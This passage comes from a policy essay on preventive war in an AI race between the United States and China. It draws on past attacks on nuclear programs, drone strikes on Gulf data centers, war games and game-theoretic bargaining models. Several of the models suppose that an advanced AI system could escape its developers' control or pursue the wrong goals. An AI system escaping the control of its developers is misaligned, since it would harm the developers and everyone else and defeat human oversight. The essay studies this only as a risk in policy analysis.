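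Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over how AGI is described, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment. But *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), also from RAND, urges national security leaders to prepare for events they may have to confront this decade, whether or not they expect much from AI. A government that prepares seriously for AGI will find it hard to convince its rivals that it considers AGI unimportant.

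Saying nothing to leaders would not solve the problem either. They can read the companies' announcements themselves, and those who grasped the stakes only during a crisis would have less time to consider alternatives to force. A good briefing could cover the whole decision, including the chance that an attack would fail or escalate, and explain why a first mover's advantage might be small. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that such advantages are easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily. If policymakers agree, they will have less reason for secrecy and haste. But if AI would in fact be decisive, an honest briefing would have to include that, and careful wording could not remove the danger.

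Governments can also take precautions that do not depend on what a rival believes about AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it. A rival that expected AGI to be decisive would still be afraid, but would have less reason to think an attack could save it.

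Such protection is expensive, however, and must be paid for before anyone knows whether an attack will come. Spare capacity and tighter security also make AI development less efficient. Mueller expects companies to resist these sacrifices unless they are convinced they are necessary, and the more valuable they think it is to reach AGI first, the less willing they will be to slow down for security.

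## What past preventive attacks and war games show

No state has openly attacked another to keep it from building advanced AI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programs, which also take years of work at a few expensive sites and can change the balance of power if they succeed. Since 1941, several governments have bombed a rival's program, and others have planned to but changed their minds. These precedents probably understate how much leaders might fear a rival's AI. A country that gets nuclear weapons becomes very hard to conquer but cannot impose its will on every rival, whereas some people expect the first owner of a superintelligence to do so.

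### Statistical tests

The theory is about the power that leaders expect a rival to have in the future, but most data record only how strong each country was at the time. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) identifies this as the main obstacle to testing the theory with statistics and develops an empirical model to deal with it.

Expectations about a shift in power can be far from reality. In mid-1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear program that had ended 12 years earlier. A data set of actual capabilities would show no coming shift in power in the Iraq case, even though fear of one helped cause the war.

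Nuclear programs reduce the problem because the kind of shift in power that leaders feared is fairly clear. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They then used statistical models to find out what made this more likely.

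Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a country when they thought it might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways, and that they accepted serious consequences to prevent this. Their findings did not support other scholars' argument that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation keeps states from attacking.

Violent conflict between the two countries was one of the warning signs of an attack. Its coefficient was 2.845 (a positive value means an attack is more likely), with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is very uncertain. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

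The simplest version of the theory has trouble explaining the role of past violence. Levy describes preventive war as mainly about power, with the particular quarrels between the two states secondary. But American officials never planned to bomb the British or French nuclear programs. They worried about the programs of countries they already regarded as enemies. The United States and China are rivals, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953, so on this one measure an attack between them looks less likely than one between Israel and Iraq did in 1981.

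The finding about retaliation is a poor guide to an AI race, because none of the targets in the study had nuclear weapons. The finding is also limited because the data include plans that leaders dropped. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon despite the risk of retaliation, but it chose to negotiate, partly because officials feared a war that would devastate Seoul.

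Actual attacks on nuclear programs are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts "more than a dozen occasions" since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and no state bombed any of their programs before that country's first weapon was ready.

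Several of the attacks that did happen came during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. A country already at war risks much less by attacking one more target. If the same is true of AI, data centers would be in far more danger during a war over Taiwan than even in a tense peacetime.

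### Attacks that great powers decided against

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew its monopoly would not last. Its position was much like that of a state that has the only AGI while rivals are catching up. Some Americans wanted to use the advantage while they had it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

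The American government never adopted the idea, and an attack would probably have failed. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated severely even without nuclear weapons.

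Moral objections also mattered. NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a huge American military buildup, rejected preventive war because it might not succeed and because many Americans would find it repugnant. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

American restraint in the 1940s is evidence against the idea that a monopolist will strike before its advantage ends. But the advantage was much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage would be, since the bombs of the 1940s could not win a war alone. We therefore cannot infer from this case whether American leaders would have held back if they had been sure of a quick victory with few losses.

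The Soviet Union lost the race to build the first atomic bomb. Its spies had reported on the Manhattan Project long before the first test, but it did not attack the project. It was fighting Germany as an American ally, and it had no practical way to bomb New Mexico. Instead it stole the design, and its first bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. Mueller thinks China might behave similarly if the United States reached AGI first.

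American officials considered force again when China was building a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

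The size of the expected shift in power seems to have been decisive in the US choice not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964. Officials disliked the prospect of a nuclear China, but they did not think it would leave the United States at China's mercy. People who believed that a rival's superintelligence would leave their country at its mercy could accept the officials' reasoning and still favor a preventive attack on the rival's AI program.

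In August 1969, after deadly fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China had already exploded a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways to deliver one, and its enormous army could have kept fighting for years. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two countries began talks that October. The Soviet government may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate. In one respect this is the closest case to an AI race between the United States and China, because both the Soviet Union and China had nuclear weapons.

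### Attacks that went ahead

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs that could threaten Israel's survival. The reactor was a single target. It had not yet started operating, so bombing it would not spread radioactive material. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in return.

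Many people came to regard the raid as a model of how to stop a nuclear program, but others disagreed. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites several critics, including Dan Reiter, whose article on the raid has "success" in quotation marks in its title, and Richard Betts, who called his "The Osirak Fallacy". The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

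The raid may also have driven Iraq's program underground. Afterwards Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more people and money and at sites that inspectors did not know about. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined weapons program. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that program. The raid closed off one route to a bomb, and Iraq might have tried another even if Israel had left the reactor alone. But the raid did not remove Iraq's wish for nuclear weapons and may have strengthened it.

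An attack on an AI project could have a similar effect. If the attack destroyed data centers but left the researchers alive, the target's government might take over AI development from companies, hide as much of it as possible, and spend far more on it. The attacker would gain some time but face a more hostile rival.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq went much further. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, calls it a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, though the Bush administration gave other reasons too. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

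Many American officials expected the 2003 Iraq war to be quick and cheap, but American troops stayed for more than eight years. Officials had also misjudged the threat from Iraq, and the two errors made each other worse, because a leader who expects an attack to be easy needs less evidence of a threat to order one. A government judging a rival's unfinished AI system could easily make both errors, because it would be guessing what the system could do and whether destroying some buildings would stop it.

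Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on June 13, 2025. Nine days later, American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. The strikes did heavy damage, but international inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

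Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again over Iran's alleged weapons program. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported that President Trump declared a later ceasefire "over" in July. In September the war showed no sign of ending. The attackers had already seen Iran's missiles reach Israeli cities, and their decision to attack anyway fits the finding that ordinary retaliation often fails to deter. The second attack also illustrates how a strike that only delays a program can leave the attacker facing the same choice again.

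| Case | Shift in power that leaders feared | Could force have stopped it? | Likely retaliation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | End of the American monopoly | Doubtful, with few bombs and hidden sites | Soviet advance into Western Europe | No attack; Soviet test in 1949 |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Modest | Probably only for a time | A wider war in Asia | No attack; Chinese test in 1964 |
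| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Growth of a small arsenal | Probably only for a time | A long land war, perhaps some nuclear weapons | No attack; talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Very large for Israel | One reactor, yes | Weak | Reactor destroyed; secret program followed |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Large, but mistaken | Yes, by occupying the country | Weak at first, then a long insurgency | Invasion; no active program found |
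| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | Very large for Israel | Uncertain | Missiles and drones across the region | Strikes in 2025; a longer war in 2026 |

In these cases, states attacked countries without nuclear weapons but refrained from attacking the largest powers. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that several conditions have to hold together before a state attacks. But six cases cannot show which condition mattered most. China and the Soviet Union could retaliate more severely than Iraq, their programs were harder to destroy, and the shift in power that American officials feared from China was smaller than the one Israel feared from Iraq.

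The cases therefore give some reason to expect restraint between the United States and China as long as leaders see AI as roughly comparable to a rival's first bomb. None involved leaders who believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If leaders came to believe this about AI, they would be under more pressure to attack than leaders were in any of these cases.

### Data centers in the Iran war

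The war with Iran also brought the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026). On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

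These attacks were retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran, not attempts to stop an AI program. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran gave a similar reason for attacking Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also reported the Guard's statement that the July attack was a response to American strikes on the construction site of an Iranian nuclear power plant.

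In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the targeting of civilian infrastructure as a way to make fighting Iran more costly. Soliman (2026) puts more weight on AI in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. He thinks Iran wanted to make people hesitate about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, but failed. Even if he is right, frightening investors in a neighboring country is very different from trying to stop a rival from building a decisive weapon.

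By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the region, one of them Iranian, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran had also published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A preventive attack on a nuclear program had thus put AI infrastructure in danger, although the original dispute was not about AI.

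The attacks are evidence of how vulnerable data centers are. An attacker can put a large computing cluster out of action by destroying its cooling system, transformers or generators. Brookings notes that owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground or add air defenses, but these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Companies rely mostly on other data centers to take over, but this doesn't always work. Tangermann (2026) reports that Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers have permanently deleted customer data.

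Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf are not a precedent for preventive strikes on Chinese data centers, which a report from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, discussed in August. Stopping a rival's AI program would take much more than interrupting cloud services, and most of the targets would be inside a country with nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centers will stay in their home countries, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. It adds that military planners will have a harder problem if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses.

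### War games of an AI race

Researchers cannot observe how governments behave when a rival is about to build AGI, but they can ask people to act it out. The tabletop game Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Its developers drew on the experience of the people who had run it 43 times over four years.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race between companies generally developed in the games. The companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". This is close to what the commitment problem predicts, and nobody told the players to attack. But "sometimes" doesn't show how often this happened, and the people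 who ran the games may remember the dramatic ones best.

Other games suggest that what players believe about the future matters more than how good a rival's AI is now. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games in which it randomly varied the rival's level of AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on players' strategies. The result is consistent with Intelligence Rising, because a rival that already has good military AI gives players no special reason to act before it is too late. It also fits the RAND exercises of Predd and colleagues, where calls for a more aggressive response came from participants who believed in a first-mover advantage.

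Players can also escalate by accident. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis simulation he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw its moves as preparations for combat. The crisis was not about AI, but steps such as moving missile launchers or guarding data centers with troops could cause the same confusion in an AI race.

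War games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, points out that players bring their own professional beliefs and tolerance for risk. According to the article, much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how and why the players decided, so the discussion afterwards is essential. Nobody dies when a player orders a strike, and a game that has to finish in an afternoon favors acting over waiting.

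AI games have a further weakness because their designers must decide what advanced AI can do, so Fearon's complaint about "AGI Calvinball" applies here too. If the rules let the first team with AGI disable everyone's nuclear weapons, the other teams have a strong reason to attack. We can learn something from their choice about how people respond to a decisive strategic advantage, but not about whether AI would provide one.

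Better games could answer narrower questions. Another article in War on the Rocks calls for games run as experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions for statistical tests. Researchers could run the same AI race dozens of times and change only whether the leading state is still vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. If players attacked just as often in both versions, that would be a reason to doubt that nuclear weapons will restrain leaders who fear losing the race.

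## Whether rivals can bargain over the shift itself

The basic bargaining model assumes that both states can foresee a shift in power and neither can stop it. But a lead in AI comes partly from decisions about how many chips to buy, how fast to train new models and whom to share them with. To that extent, the shift is endogenous, meaning that it results from a state's own choices. A state might therefore choose not to grow stronger, either in return for something from its rival or because it expects an attack otherwise.

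### Trading power instead of promises

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state that frightens its rival doesn't give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods, as in the standard version, but their offers also divide a stock of military resources. Each side's share of these resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. Chadefaux proved that under these conditions the two states never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

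The earlier two-period example shows why. A attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 70% to 10%, so war now is worth 1.3 to A and the best credible peace only 1.2. Suppose B gives up part of its buildup, so that A's chance falls only to 30%. A can then get as much as 0.4 in the second period (0.3 plus B's cost of fighting), and peace can be worth 1.4 to A if B also hands over the entire prize today. If B gave up the whole buildup, any split that gave A between 65% and 75% of the prize in both periods would be better for both than war.

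B will keep this deal next year even if there is no penalty for breaking it. It will have scrapped ships it would need to fight, so it will be too weak to gain by doing so.

The proof assumes that there are two states, each acting as a single decision-maker, and that each knows everything relevant, including what the other has actually given up. It also assumes that the states can adjust the balance of power as finely as they like and that the resources are useful only for fighting.

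States have made trades of this kind. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the Americans destroyed battleships they were still building. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects a buildup to cause trouble may never start one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a buildup that never happened leaves few records.

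### Where the trade breaks down

Chadefaux also examined why states might fight even though they could bargain over power. One reason is that they cannot always transfer the right amount of power. Knowledge and experience are hard to give up, and some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, arrive all at once. The rising state may then have to concede either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it endangers itself instead. Superintelligence could be an extreme case if a system just short of it had little military value and the finished system were decisive.

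Bargaining is also harder when the source of power is valuable in itself. Land feeds civilians as well as armies, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. He found that bargaining can fail in such cases if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state wants a large concession now to protect its future position, and the rising state is too impatient to make it.

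Third parties can also make a bargain harder to reach, because a state that disarms to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against all the others. This problem matters less for AI while the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Domestic politics may matter more. After Japan's prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi signed a second naval agreement in 1930, an assassin tried to kill him. A new government might also restart whatever the old one had stopped.

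### What the United States and China could trade

Two rivals could bargain over the pace of AI development, for example by delaying the largest training runs. They could limit computing power, which is the easiest part of AI to count because chips, like ships, are physical objects. They could also give each other access to their best models so that neither pulled far ahead, or the leader could offer its rival a share of the economic gains.

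The first two would limit the shift directly. Sharing models would do so by strengthening the state that is behind, but Karl Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious while making it better able to attack. A share of the gains would not change the balance of power. It could pay a state for slowing down, but an offer to share wealth later would be another promise made before the lead exists. Mueller thinks inducements work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

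A country would give up much more by slowing AI than by giving up a weapon. Countries saved money by limiting their battleships, but a country that stopped developing AI would lose medicines, products and profits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide.

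In the two-period example, these benefits can make a deal impossible. The prize is worth 2 over both periods, and war would destroy 0.2. Suppose that AI would add 0.3, and that the winner of a war could still develop it. Together, the two states could then expect 2.1 from fighting (2.3 minus 0.2). If they agreed to freeze AI development, they would have only 2 to divide, so no split could give both as much as they expect from war. A freeze can satisfy both states only if AI would add less than war would destroy.

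A deal that kept AI's benefits but stopped either side from getting ahead would leave them the full 2.3. The closest precedent in Chadefaux's article is the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951 France, West Germany and their partners placed two industries essential to war under a common authority, which could fine members that broke the rules. Monitoring gave France early warning of any secret rearmament, while German industry could still grow. But Germany had just lost a war and was under occupation, and neither the United States nor China would start from that position.

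### When the threat of attack deters the shift

A state may also give up a buildup without getting anything in return. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (*International Organization*, 2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. In their model, a rival that could see the investment perfectly would attack to stop it, so the state never makes it and peace prevails. War becomes possible when the state might arm in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact, because the rival may then attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

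A simpler game shows how this leads to mistaken wars. Suppose B can give up 4 units of payoff to start a weapons project that is worth 10 to B if it succeeds. A would lose 10 if the project succeeded and 2 if it attacked, and an attack would certainly stop the project. If A can see what B is doing, it will attack whenever B starts the project, so B never starts it.

Now suppose A cannot observe B at all. If A never attacked, B would start the project. If A always attacked, B would have no reason to start, and A would bear the losses of attacking a country with no project. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. B starts the project 20% of the time, so A expects to lose as much by waiting (20% of 10, or 2) as by attacking. A attacks 60% of the time, so B's expected gain from the project (40% of 10, or 4) equals its cost. Since A attacks without knowing what B has done, four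 out of five attacks hit a country with no project.

When attacks are easier, a larger share of them are mistakes. If an attack lowered A's payoff by only 1, B would start the project just 10% of the time, and nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern.

The game also suggests that monitoring does not have to be perfect to deter B. If A could detect at least 60% of projects, B would lose on average by starting one, even if A never attacked without evidence. But if commercial benefits doubled the value of B's project to 20, A would have to detect about 80%.

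This kind of deterrence has not stopped the United States and China from openly developing AI. Perhaps neither government expects a shift large enough to justify a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat may also not be believable. The important uncertainties are how close a rival is to a decisive system and what it plans to do with it. Either could lead to a mistaken attack, because a government might be unable to tell whether a rival's large new data center will serve customers or train a system that could disable the government's weapons.

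Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models where states know exactly how power will shift. The two results are about different kinds of uncertainty. A state that is unsure how strong its rival will become may wait and see, but if it suspects the rival of hiding something, it may think that waiting is what the rival wants.

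### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Any agreement to limit AI would need a way to catch cheating. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need very close access to find a violation. AI is also becoming part of nearly everything that armies and companies do, so that access would expose many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

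Other technologies have usually had only one of these problems:

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it used throughout the economy and armed forces? | What this means for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Yes, battleships have heavy guns and armor | Yes | States could limit battleships without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | No, the same plants can make fuel or bombs | No | Inspections are necessary but reveal little else |
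| AI | Mostly no | Increasingly | Inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn too much |

For this reason Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. An inspector at a power reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector verifying what an AI model is for might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it.

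Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against limits on how states use AI. It is weaker against a limit on the total number of advanced chips or the size of training runs, because nobody would have to judge whether a model was military. Inspectors could learn something from buildings, power lines and chip deliveries without reading any code. But such a limit would work only if computing power largely determined what AI could do. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American restrictions on chip sales did not stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. Better algorithms could let a country stay within a limit on chips and still get ahead.

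Vaynman and Volpe would rather keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on special hardware or stay on separate networks. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

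They cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used similar launch sites. By the 1970s both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos, mainly to protect them from attack, while space rockets still took off from above-ground pads. Each side could then tell the other's missiles from its space rockets. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

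The cartel would require conditions that may not hold in a race to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say it would work only if no state expected a large military advantage from getting AGI first, and if any secret lead would be short and limited. Otherwise, the temptation to cheat would be too great. Such an agreement is therefore most realistic when the coming shift in power is small, which is also when preventive war is least likely. It might still prevent a mistaken war by showing that a rival's military AI was less advanced than its enemies feared. But labeling military systems would do little if the danger came from a general-purpose civilian model that a government could put to military use overnight.

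### When restraint pays without a treaty

In the models discussed so far, the rising state always wants to become stronger and holds back only because of a deal or a threat. But many AI researchers think that a sufficiently advanced system might escape its developers' control and harm everyone, including the country that built it. Scholars have recently built three models of a race between two states to study whether that risk would give each state a reason to slow down even without a deal or a threat.

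Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two equal countries will develop AGI. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of losing control, misuse or war. Cooperation can be stable if:

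(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival does not. For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%, so that the gain is 2. Each country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost of acceleration | Both keep the normal pace | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Keep the normal pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
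| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. When the cost is 3, neither country gains by accelerating first, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that even countries that both fear the risks will need ways to share information and verify what each side is doing if they are to cooperate.

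They also let the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Commercial pressure can then undo an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise support. Suppose c is 3, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, and each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Mutual restraint then fails if accelerating alone earns a country just 0.12 more per period than restraint does, even though AGI itself is worth 10. If the countries can instead detect and punish cheating, restraint is easier to maintain, provided that AGI seems far enough away and mutual restraint brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

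### How much fear a moratorium needs

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. It models two states, a leader and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that pauses may still finish first, but its chances are lower if its rival races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C.

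A pause by both states is stable if the laggard has no reason to break it, which requires:

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e<sup>−r/σ</sup>)P − 1

Here r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, P is the leader's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. The table gives the results for several cases, including the point at which a state would pause without having to trust its rival.

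| Case | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Both pause without needing trust if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with a more uncertain race (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader has an 80% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

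In the first case, a mutual pause can be stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Government leaders who think human extinction is far worse than foreign domination would easily meet that condition. Below a ratio of 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state would pause if it expected the other to, so they still have to trust each other.

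A mutual pause requires more fear of the danger when the race is unequal, because the laggard gains more by racing while the leader pauses. If C is 3 in the last case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. At slightly higher values the laggard pauses too, and trust is no longer a problem because the leader would have paused anyway. Since China is currently behind, its view of the danger may matter more to a moratorium than America's.

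These thresholds depend heavily on what leaders believe about the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. At 5%, the threshold for two equal rivals nearly doubles, to 2.9. The model also assumes that a less dangerous race gives a smaller gain in speed. Without that assumption, the threshold would rise further.

The two models differ on whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the full cost falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, so holding back alone achieves nothing, and an all-out race remains possible however terrible the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses might still win and build a safe system, so a state that fears the risk enough will pause whatever its rival does. This more hopeful result depends on the pausing state having a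 real chance of winning, and on the race ending when the first state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might instead carry on and build an unsafe system.

Abraham and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that governments are becoming more worried. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and several governments then founded safety institutes. But concern does not always lead to restraint. Abraham and colleagues also note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed the importance of national leadership in the technology.

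### When states can also attack

Neither of these models lets a state attack its rival. Root (2026) adds that option in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where the players are the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest version each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike both make the conflict worse.

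Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's model but can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Repetition helps only if a state that has been cheated can still punish the cheater later, and a wonder weapon or a successful first strike might make that impossible.

Root finds that two rival states could cooperate to keep AGI from spreading when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both of them, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI with the wrong goals. In his model, as in the other two, a large enough common danger can change what rivals want, even when sabotage is an option.

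A shared danger could ease the commitment problem in a way that promises cannot. If B fears losing control of its own AI, it will still want to go slowly next year, so A has less need to rely on B's word. The danger also means the states give up less by freezing. In the earlier example, a freeze failed if AI would add 0.3 to the prize. If AI also carried a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which the two states would lose 1 in total, AI would add only 0.15 in expectation. A freeze would then be better than war again, unless the winner of a war could develop AI slowly and safely.

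But the same fear gives a state another reason to attack a rival that refuses to slow down. In the earlier example, the leader who doubted that AI would be decisive held back because a strike would have prevented an expected loss of 3 but risked one of 7.5. Suppose this leader also sees a 15% chance that the rival will lose control of its AI, and considers that as bad as a nuclear war. The strike would then prevent an expected loss of 9.75, which is more than the 7.5 it risks, so attacking looks worthwhile.

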